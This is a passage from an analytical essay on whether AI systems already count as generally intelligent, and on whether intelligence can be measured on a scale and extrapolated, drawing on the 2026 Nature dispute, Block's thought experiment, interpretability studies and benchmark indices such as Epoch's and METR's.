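Chollet accepts that a machine could show intelligence by learning new skills efficiently. Other critics argue that no performance could show intelligence, because a process without intelligence might produce the same behaviour. *Nature* published a dispute about this question in 2026, after four academics argued in the journal that AGI had already arrived.

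### The case in *Nature*

The four, all at the University of California, San Diego, were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for their university, they require breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them admitting that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic.

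The main principle of Chen's team is that machines should face the same standard as people. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Nobody requires a person to be infallible or to master every subject, so the team doesn't require this of a machine either.

Chen's team sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems. The highest is making revolutionary discoveries, which few people do. The team concludes that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough evidence of intelligence.

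Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, found an inconsistency in the argument. The definition measures machines against human tasks, but when critics object that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen's team calls the objection anthropocentric. The team could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, which would narrow their claim to intelligence in tasks that need no body but still leave it substantial.

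The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more serious problem in the same discussion. We infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because we know that the person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations.

Suppose that 80% of people who understand the law pass a certain exam, compared with 1% of people who don't. Someone who starts with even odds that a candidate understands the law should be 99% sure after a pass. A language model, however, may have read thousands of past questions and answers. If 40% of models that don't understand the law would pass anyway, a pass should raise even odds only to 67%. The same score can therefore justify different conclusions about people and machines, even when both are held to one standard. A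 pass is still evidence of understanding, and it is stronger evidence if examiners choose questions that a model without understanding would be unlikely to answer correctly.

### The reply and its premises

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their short response in *Nature*. They accuse Chen's team of the "conceptual error" of mistaking increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations for intelligence itself. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces Capraro's summary of the case. He says that people who announce AGI have changed its definition, confused benchmark scores with the ability to handle novelty, and ignored that different processes can produce the same output.

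Quattrociocchi and his co-authors appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence only by an agent's results across many environments, however the agent obtains them. This definition supports their demand for success in a wider range of situations, but it undermines their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour.

The rest of their reply contains an argument that would apply however well models performed:

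1. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour.
2. Language models produce their behaviour by statistical approximation.
3. Statistical approximation is not intelligence.
4. So a model's behaviour, however impressive, does not show that it is intelligent.

To support the first premise, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen. This didn't show that the pigeons had grasped the abstract idea of a person. The critics conclude from such cases that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying process supports judgement or reliable generalisation.

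That conclusion is too strong, because changing the task can distinguish processes that look alike. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes a later experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. On their own turn, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one the other bee had used. An exact imitator would have chosen the distant ball, so the bees' behaviour revealed something about what they had learned.

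### Block's table of conversations

The best argument for the first premise is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation on any subject without working out a single reply.

1. A very large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible.
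2. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the reply it contains.
3. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and prints the next reply from one of them.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, however wide the range of possible questions, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

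Block's argument excludes at least one kind of process from counting as intelligent, but many others still could, including ones unlike those in human minds. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also says that if engineers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not theirs, just as our intelligence doesn't belong to our parents.

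The example also shows how behaviourism and functionalism differ. A behaviourist identifies intelligence with a capacity to behave in certain ways, so Block's machine would count as intelligent. A functionalist identifies mental states by their causal roles, meaning what causes them, how they affect one another and what behaviour they lead to. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists think behaviourists attribute minds to things that have none. Functionalists can therefore say that the machine lacks the right internal organisation without requiring that organisation to be biological.

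### Systems too small for the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could type any of 1,000 sentences at each turn, 30 turns would allow 10^90 sequences of the judge's remarks, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits, so it can't store a reply for every possible conversation and has to compute most of its replies from something much more compact.

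Maudlin answers that practical impossibility doesn't affect a conceptual point. In his view, once we know that an unintelligent system could behave in the right way, we can ask how large such a system must be, and language models show that it can be quite small. He is right about the conceptual point, but his claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. Block judges the table unintelligent because it only looks up other people's replies, and that reason doesn't apply to a system that computes its own.

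Gilestro also estimates that Llama 3.1 70B is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text, and argues that it therefore can't have stored all of that text. He accepts that models memorise particular passages and test questions, and that compression doesn't prove understanding, since an ordinary file-compression program understands nothing. A model much smaller than its training text must exploit the structure of that text somehow, but its size alone doesn't show whether it does so by something like reasoning.

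Block also discusses a subtler kind of borrowed performance. Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the brilliance of his play is entirely theirs. A language model that repeats a well-known explanation may be doing something similar. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture is harder to explain as copying, because there was no existing disproof to copy, even if people had invented the techniques it used.

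### Evidence from inside networks

The second premise, that models work by statistical approximation, accurately describes the goal of pretraining. But a training goal doesn't determine how a network achieves it, and researchers have found some structured methods inside networks.

Gilestro describes a study by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They did not show the network any boards. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read particular facts from the network's internal activity, such as what occupies a given square, and could reconstruct the board accurately. Karvonen (2024) found the same for chess with a 50-million-parameter model, including details such as whether a piece was pinned.

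Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so nine plus five is two. The network first memorised the training examples, then developed a general procedure that used trigonometry to combine the numbers. Statistical training therefore produced an algorithm, at least in this small network and for this simple task.

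The Othello and chess results are open to several objections. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the network's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as expected, and Karvonen was able to manipulate his model's estimate of the players' skill. A network might also track the board with many separate rules of thumb that work in common positions but fail in unusual ones. A probe tested mainly on common positions could hardly distinguish these rules from a general model of the game.

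A sceptic can also say, as Gilestro acknowledges, that a network represents the board because doing so helps prediction, and that useful prediction is not yet understanding. The Yale Review argues that the strange and inconsistent errors of language models show that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. These are reasonable objections to the claim that models understand the world as people do, but Chen's team doesn't make that claim. The studies do refute the simpler view that networks learn only which words or moves tend to occur together.

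Chen and his co-authors set a much lower standard, under which a system has a world model if it can correctly answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. This can be tested without looking inside the network, but a large enough table of answers would also pass. The studies of networks' internal activity are therefore a better reply to Block than the commentary's definition.

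In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models at all. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, but that we do have one for language models, since we know that developers built them by optimising token prediction. He doesn't rule out AGI in principle, but says that establishing it would take behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

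No machine could pass that test if its engineers understood it completely, because they could explain everything it did by its mechanism. The test would also make a person's intelligence depend on our ignorance of the brain. If neuroscientists explained every step by which a mathematician found a proof, we would have learned how her intelligence works, and would have no reason to deny that she is intelligent. We also can't infer which procedure a network learned just from knowing that it learned by optimising predictions. Nanda's team had to study the trained network to find out.

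### The charge of circularity

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers have made the usual evidence of intelligence worthless by designing systems to produce it. Turing proposed language as a sign of thought, and engineers then optimised models to produce convincing language. Salvaggio calls a language model a system built to deceive functionalists, and says it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it.

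He describes functionalism as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were, though that view is closer to behaviourism. His point about evidence doesn't depend on the label. A sign becomes less reliable when someone optimises for it. Block gives an early example, a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

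The charge therefore counts heavily against the Turing test, the lowest tier of the evidence in *Nature*. It is much weaker against tasks in which imitating success is as hard as succeeding. For example, a proof that merely looks correct won't pass the proof checker Lean. Salvaggio largely concedes this for programming, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His better examples are tasks in which the words stand for something else, such as testimony about police violence or comfort for a lonely person. A model can write as if a police officer had beaten it, but it has never been beaten.

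That shows that a convincing text can misrepresent its source, but not that the source lacks intelligence, since an intelligent novelist can invent the same testimony. Training for a test isn't always circular either. Medical schools prepare students for exams, and the results are still informative if the exams include questions the students haven't practised.

### Ockham's razor and the mutilated chessboard

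To support the third premise, that statistical approximation isn't intelligence, critics need to explain what it lacks. They often say it lacks "real" understanding. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, replies with Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than an explanation needs. He allows that real understanding may be a legitimate idea, but only if it makes a detectable difference.

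He puts the argument in terms of probability. Let B be everything we observe about a system's behaviour, M everything we learn about its mechanism, and E the extra essence that is supposed to separate real intelligence from imitation. If B and M are equally likely whether or not E is present, then

P(E | B, M) = P(E)

The evidence doesn't change the probability of E. A critic who gives a model a 5% chance of real understanding will still give it 5% after any test or any discovery about its workings, so the critic isn't responding to evidence.

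The argument works only against an essence, E, with no detectable consequences. It does not answer Block's objection, because anyone who opened his machine would find the lookup table, and Gilestro counts such discoveries as evidence. It also does not prove that models have real understanding. If nothing could reveal E, there is no more evidence for it than against it, and it is sensible to stop using the idea.

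Quattrociocchi and colleagues can answer that they mean a detectable difference, robustness when circumstances change. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses a puzzle that shows how this could work. The puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed. One solver tries every arrangement and finds that none works. Another notices that each domino covers one light and one dark square, while the two missing squares were the same colour, so the numbers of light and dark squares no longer match. Both solvers answer "no", but on a far larger board the first would never finish, while the second would answer at once.

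Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer a solver's method from its success, since a method that works only on the test could have produced the same score. He is right that success can't make the inference certain, but well-chosen variations can make one method much more likely than another, as the puzzle shows. Roitblat also predicted that current models would not solve "insight problems", which require a new way of seeing the question, unless someone had already published the answer. The Erdős proofs are evidence against that prediction, at least if any of those problems needed insight.

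The critics illustrate a difference in process with a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), which compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that the models often reached the same verdicts as human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The critics call this "epistemia", the replacement of real evaluation with plausible text.

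Gilestro reads the same study very differently. He reports that the six models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the human participants, who weren't experts, did no better than chance. He argues that it is a double standard to call the models' performance an illusion and the humans' worse performance judgement. He is right that using different criteria doesn't make a judge less intelligent. But confidence without good evidence is still a fault, and high average accuracy doesn't excuse it. Researchers can measure this fault, and developers might be able to reduce it. Gilestro cites work from 2022 in which language models predicted fairly well whether their own answers were correct, and larger models predicted this better.

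### What better performance could answer

The objections to the *Nature* commentary differ in what it would take to answer them.

| Objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Models rely on methods that work only on familiar tests | Reliable success on new and altered problems |
| Developers trained models to produce the signs of intelligence | Success where imitation is no easier than the task itself |
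| A process like Block's table could produce the same behaviour | Evidence about the system's size and internal workings |
| A statistical process cannot be intelligent, whatever it computes | Nothing, unless the critic says what is missing |

Only the last objection would apply no matter what models do, which makes it a category-error charge in the full sense. It also has the least support. The critics are right that different processes can produce the same behaviour, but this shows only that performance can't guarantee intelligence. Performance could still be evidence of intelligence, since most of what we believe about other people's minds also rests on evidence that falls short of a guarantee.

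The demand for robustness is a much better objection, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues can point to real failures. But it turns their charge of a category error into a forecast, or at least into a claim about the models of early 2026. Gilestro proposes that sceptics commit in advance to a test that someone could actually run and that would also count as evidence in a person or an animal. The three critics name the right kind of property but don't say how reliable a model would have to be to satisfy them. Without that threshold, they could dismiss each new success as another benchmark result, just as their opponents could dismiss each new failure as a minor gap.

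Some of their other evidence has the same limitation. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That gain depends on costs, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, as well as on what the systems can do. A critic who thinks statistical processes can't be intelligent would also have no reason to reconsider if the gain turned out to be larger.

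### Libraries, markets and agents

Other critics think it is a mistake to picture a large model as an individual mind at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls the discussion of models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". It compares models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, and describes language models as a new form of information retrieval.

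Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They describe social technologies as ways of reducing a complicated world to a manageable summary. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a census sorts millions of people into categories that officials can use. A language model also summarises an enormous body of text and lets people draw on it in ordinary language. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot deals indirectly with the many people who wrote its training data, though it feels like talking to a machine.

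Whether a model is more like a reader or a library affects the case for training it on copyrighted books. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended such training by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and creates new knowledge. The Yale Review points out that this defence makes no sense if the model is more like a library.

Farrell and Shalizi use the term "category error" for the belief that large models are self-motivated agents in the making. The comparison with a library suits a pretrained model that answers one question at a time. It poorly describes the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which, unlike a library, worked for days and decided what to try next. Reinforcement learning weakens the comparison further, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task, whether or not anyone has written down how to do it.

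Bureaucracies are a closer match for such agents. They carry out long projects, divide work into steps and respond to results. Farrell and Shalizi say that bureaucracies do this without intentions of their own, and they could say the same of AI agents. Their claim is also harder to refute because it includes the word "self-motivated", and these agents work on goals that people give them. Chen's team agrees that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts a task, but thinks that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. A system without motives of its own might therefore still be very good at pursuing the goals it is given.

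The cultural-technology view is most persuasive as an account of where models' abilities come from and how they will affect society. It rules out intelligence only if nothing can be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent. A good teacher seems to be both, since she passes on what others discovered and also thinks for herself. New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Farrell granted that models had improved on various measures but kept his view. This is consistent, because the view is mainly about what kind of thing a model is.

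Farrell and Shalizi make one prediction that performance could test. They argue that training a statistical model to do well on average makes it worse in rare situations, and that it may fail without warning at anything "genuinely novel". GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their research agents fits the claim better, though novelty may not have been the cause.

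## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can be extrapolated

Someone can accept that AI systems are intelligent and still deny that intelligence comes in amounts. On that view, asking how much intelligence another tenfold increase in compute will add is like asking how much nationality it will add, and no curve can show how far a system is from AGI. People who forecast AGI commonly speak of intelligence as a quantity, and this version of the category-error charge is aimed at that way of speaking.

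### Altman's logarithm and Aschenbrenner's school grades

Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also claimed that "linearly increasing intelligence" has super-exponential economic value, and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

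The scaling laws that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams fitted predict loss and contain no variable for intelligence. Altman, however, says that scaling laws accurately predict gains in intelligence over many orders of magnitude.

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times GPT-2's training compute, and he estimates that better algorithms added a further 10- to 100-fold gain. He expected the combined measure, "effective compute", to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which could produce models as smart as PhDs or experts.

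He admits that the comparison with children is "highly imperfect" and that GPT-4's abilities were uneven. Lawfare nevertheless called the comparison the first leap of faith in his argument. Hardly anyone disputes that GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-2. But forecasting another jump of the same size also requires measuring the distance between models, and school grades don't show whether the step from preschool to high school equals the step from high school to a doctorate.

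### Order, distance and zero

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classificatory concepts such as "warm", comparative concepts such as "warmer", and quantitative concepts such as temperature.

How much information a number carries depends on its scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so any rescaling that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so only the unit and the zero point can change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one quantity is twice another.

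Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on an intelligence test, and each used ten times the compute of the one before.

| Version of the scores | Model A | Model B | Model C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 300 | 500 |
| Square root | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Multiplied by 1.8, plus 32 | 50 | 68 | 86 | 18 | 18 |

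If the test only ranks the models, all four versions are equally valid, and whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing depends on which version is used. If the original scores form an interval scale, only the last row is a permitted rescaling, and progress really is steady.

Altman's claim has the same problem, because the same scaling law can show progress slowing, holding steady or accelerating, depending on the measure. By the published Chinchilla constants, the loss above the floor is 0.247 nats for Chinchilla, 0.124 for a model with 100 times the compute and 0.062 for one with 10,000 times. Measured in nats, the improvement shrinks from 0.123 to 0.062. Measured in halvings, it is constant at one for each hundredfold increase in compute, as Altman's logarithm implies. Measured by the reciprocal of the excess loss, which is about 4, 8 and 16 for the three models, progress accelerates.

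Altman's claim is testable only with a measure of intelligence that doesn't already have the logarithm built in, and his essay doesn't name one. His claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence has the same problem, because spacing the units of intelligence differently could make value rise in a straight line.

### Michell's objection to psychology

The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), on the blog Notes from the Circus, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts. It relies on a 1997 paper by Joel Michell, who said that the instances of a quantity are ordered and add up, as two metres and three metres make five. Length and mass have this structure, while sex and nationality don't. Michell held that whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific question, and that psychologists had built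 tests without first investigating it.

An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group. The scale has no true zero, so someone with a score of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. The essay compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

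Measuring intelligence in money would give a proper ratio scale. The essay cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. But profit depends on what customers will pay, which can change while intelligence stays the same, as when machine translation drives down a translator's rates.

Defenders of measurement usually cite Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a common factor, now called g. The pattern has held for over a century. The essay accepts it but points to a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities help one another develop. For example, reading helps a child learn history, and history gives her more to read. Test scores then correlate even though no single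 quantity causes them to.

This matters less for prediction, because a total score can be informative whichever explanation is right. People used thermometers long before anyone explained temperature by the motion of molecules, even though temperatures don't add (two cups of water at 20°C don't make one at 40°C). Simple laws stated in terms of temperature kept holding, and that justified the scale. A scale of machine intelligence could be justified in the same way, so Michell's complaint, applied to AI, is a demand for evidence that might yet arrive.

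Legg and Hutter's formula assigns every agent a single number, but that number depends on the choice of programming language. The formula weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length varies between languages. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitably chosen language, the agent that the theory treats as ideal scores close to the minimum, and any computable policy, including one of doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. The languages in the proof are contrived, and a sensible one might give sensible rankings, but the formula provides no basis for choosing it.

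### Profiles that cross

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar objection without relying on any formula. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them. One scheme might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different score. They apply this to forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", arguing that a curve can show intelligence growing exponentially only if all the intelligences on it can be ranked in a single order.

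Two invented systems show the difficulty.

| | Mathematics | Running a project | Average, equal weights | Average, projects counting double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| System B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Neither system is simply more intelligent than the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have such profiles, with superhuman strengths alongside failures that few people would share, and they call this "strange intelligence". An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may therefore still be very capable, just as people are capable despite falling for optical illusions, so critics cannot rely on such errors as evidence. By the same reasoning, enthusiasts cannot rely on a high IQ test score, which is weak evidence of what else a system can do.

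The argument has less force where profiles don't cross. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, any weighting that gives every task some importance will rank it higher. Comparisons between distant generations of models come close to this case, since it is hard to name many useful tasks at which GPT-2 beats GPT-6 Astra. Calling the later model "more intelligent" is then fair, although the size of the difference still depends on the weights.

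The scaling thesis also doesn't strictly require a single scale. A definition of AGI can set a human-level standard for each ability separately, just as an airline sets separate limits for a suitcase's length, width and weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally to produce a percentage, but a system with the full score in all ten would meet their standard under any weighting. Showing that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't show that scaling can't reach AGI, though it does mean that forecasters can't predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating a single curve.

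### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disputes to two underlying views of intelligence. Realists believe in one universal capacity, which people, animals and machines possess to different degrees. Pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings. According to the paper, most researchers lean one way without saying so, and some hold positions in between.

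Desert ants illustrate the dispute. They find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. A realist says ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path. A pluralist answers that "path planning" is a description an observer imposes, and that ants and people are solving different problems.

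Realists and pluralists interpret the same scaling curves differently. Realists take improvement across many tasks as a sign that models are converging on general intelligence, and Oldenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Pluralists see developers getting better at their own benchmarks. In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

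Oldenburg and colleagues say that one mark of pluralism is rejecting comparisons between systems "as category error." That strong form of the view is too broad. As they point out, if each cognitive strategy counts as intelligent in its own setting, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. AI models are also easier to compare with each other than ants are with people, because models can attempt the same job under the same conditions.

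Realism, however, supports the case for scaling less than its advocates might hope. Someone can believe in a universal capacity without believing that all systems fall into a single ranking, because the best design may depend on the time, memory and energy available. Chollet's work fits the realist side, since ARC-AGI is meant to test one general capacity, yet he is among the best-known critics of scaling.

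### One factor or eighteen scales

The most practical reply to the pluralists is that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. If models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at law and programming, a single number predicts a good deal about their performance, whatever it measures.

Researchers disagree about how many numbers it takes to describe a language model's abilities. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a method with many scales, lists three studies that reached different answers. In 2023, Ilic found one general factor behind language models' scores, while Burnell and colleagues found three. In 2025, Burnham of Epoch AI found two, which his title called "general capability" and "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

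The team attributes the differences partly to the choice of tests and partly to the models. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind g, detects only abilities in which the tested systems differ. If every model can write grammatical English and none can learn on the job, neither ability will show up as a factor, though both matter. The method gives stable results for humans because human populations change slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months. A strong common factor is therefore good evidence about how existing models compare, but weaker evidence that a new training method will raise all abilities together.

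Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, report that scores on ARC-AGI correspond only loosely to people's preferences between chatbots, or to results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. They propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, starting from a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. Much of the difficulty remains, because expected performance depends on how often each task comes up, and someone has to choose those frequencies.

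Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure each ability separately. They wrote instructions for rating how much a question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, from 0 to "5 or above" on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

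The profiles of the 15 tested models do cross. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models were better at logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. To the team's surprise, they were also better at questions about other people's beliefs, though the tests included only about 300 of these. Going from the second-largest model in a family to the largest added little on these scales.

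The team used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. They measured how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast scores 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast. This is a weak baseline for judging the 18 scales, since a single ability score combined with a single difficulty rating for each question would also beat 0.5. The team also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as all 18.

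Zhou and colleagues say the abilities they measure lie on a ratio scale. Having many scales solves the problem of weights, but it doesn't establish the distances between levels on each scale. Part of their evidence for the ratings is that GPT-4o's closely match those of five people, but the correlation they report compares only rank orders. It supports the claim that level 4 is harder than level 3, but can't show that the step between them equals the step from 1 to 2.

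### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two widely used yardsticks try to supply the distances. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score by means of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In a standard version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

- c is the model's capability.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
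- s sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. This can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. If s is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models 10, 20 and 30 points above it score 73%, 88% and 95%. Steady progress on the index can therefore look like a slowdown on any one benchmark as models approach its maximum score.

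| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. By this measure, progress accelerated in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

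The zero of the index is arbitrary, so Astra's score of 167 doesn't mean it is a third more capable than GPT-4, which scored 125.8. Rates of progress can be compared if the index is an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability, but this holds only if the assumed formula is right. A different S-shaped curve would space the models differently and could make the acceleration larger or smaller.

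The ADeLe Team objects that the scale itself shifts as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks. This is true in principle, but the shifts so far look small beside the trend. For example, o1 has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. The team also objects that a single dimension hides cases where two models are each better at different things, which is harder to answer. If the index contains many tests of mathematics and few of running a project, a model could gain 15 points by improving greatly at the first without improving at the second.

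### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It collects tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

Hours form a ratio scale, so a 12-hour task is twice as long as a 6-hour one, but they measure the task. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, and longer tasks aren't always harder to think through. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise that combines ten simple additions and requires every answer to be right. It takes longer than a single addition and models fail it more often, though it requires no more skill with numbers.

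Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task. If that chance is small, halving it roughly doubles the model's horizon. If the chance keeps halving at regular intervals, the same progress looks different depending on what is plotted. The horizon in hours rises faster and faster, the number of doublings rises in a straight line, and the error rate falls by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches zero.

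METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months.

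By then METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers any higher measurement unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. METR's tasks can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down since the spring.

### From a straight line to a date

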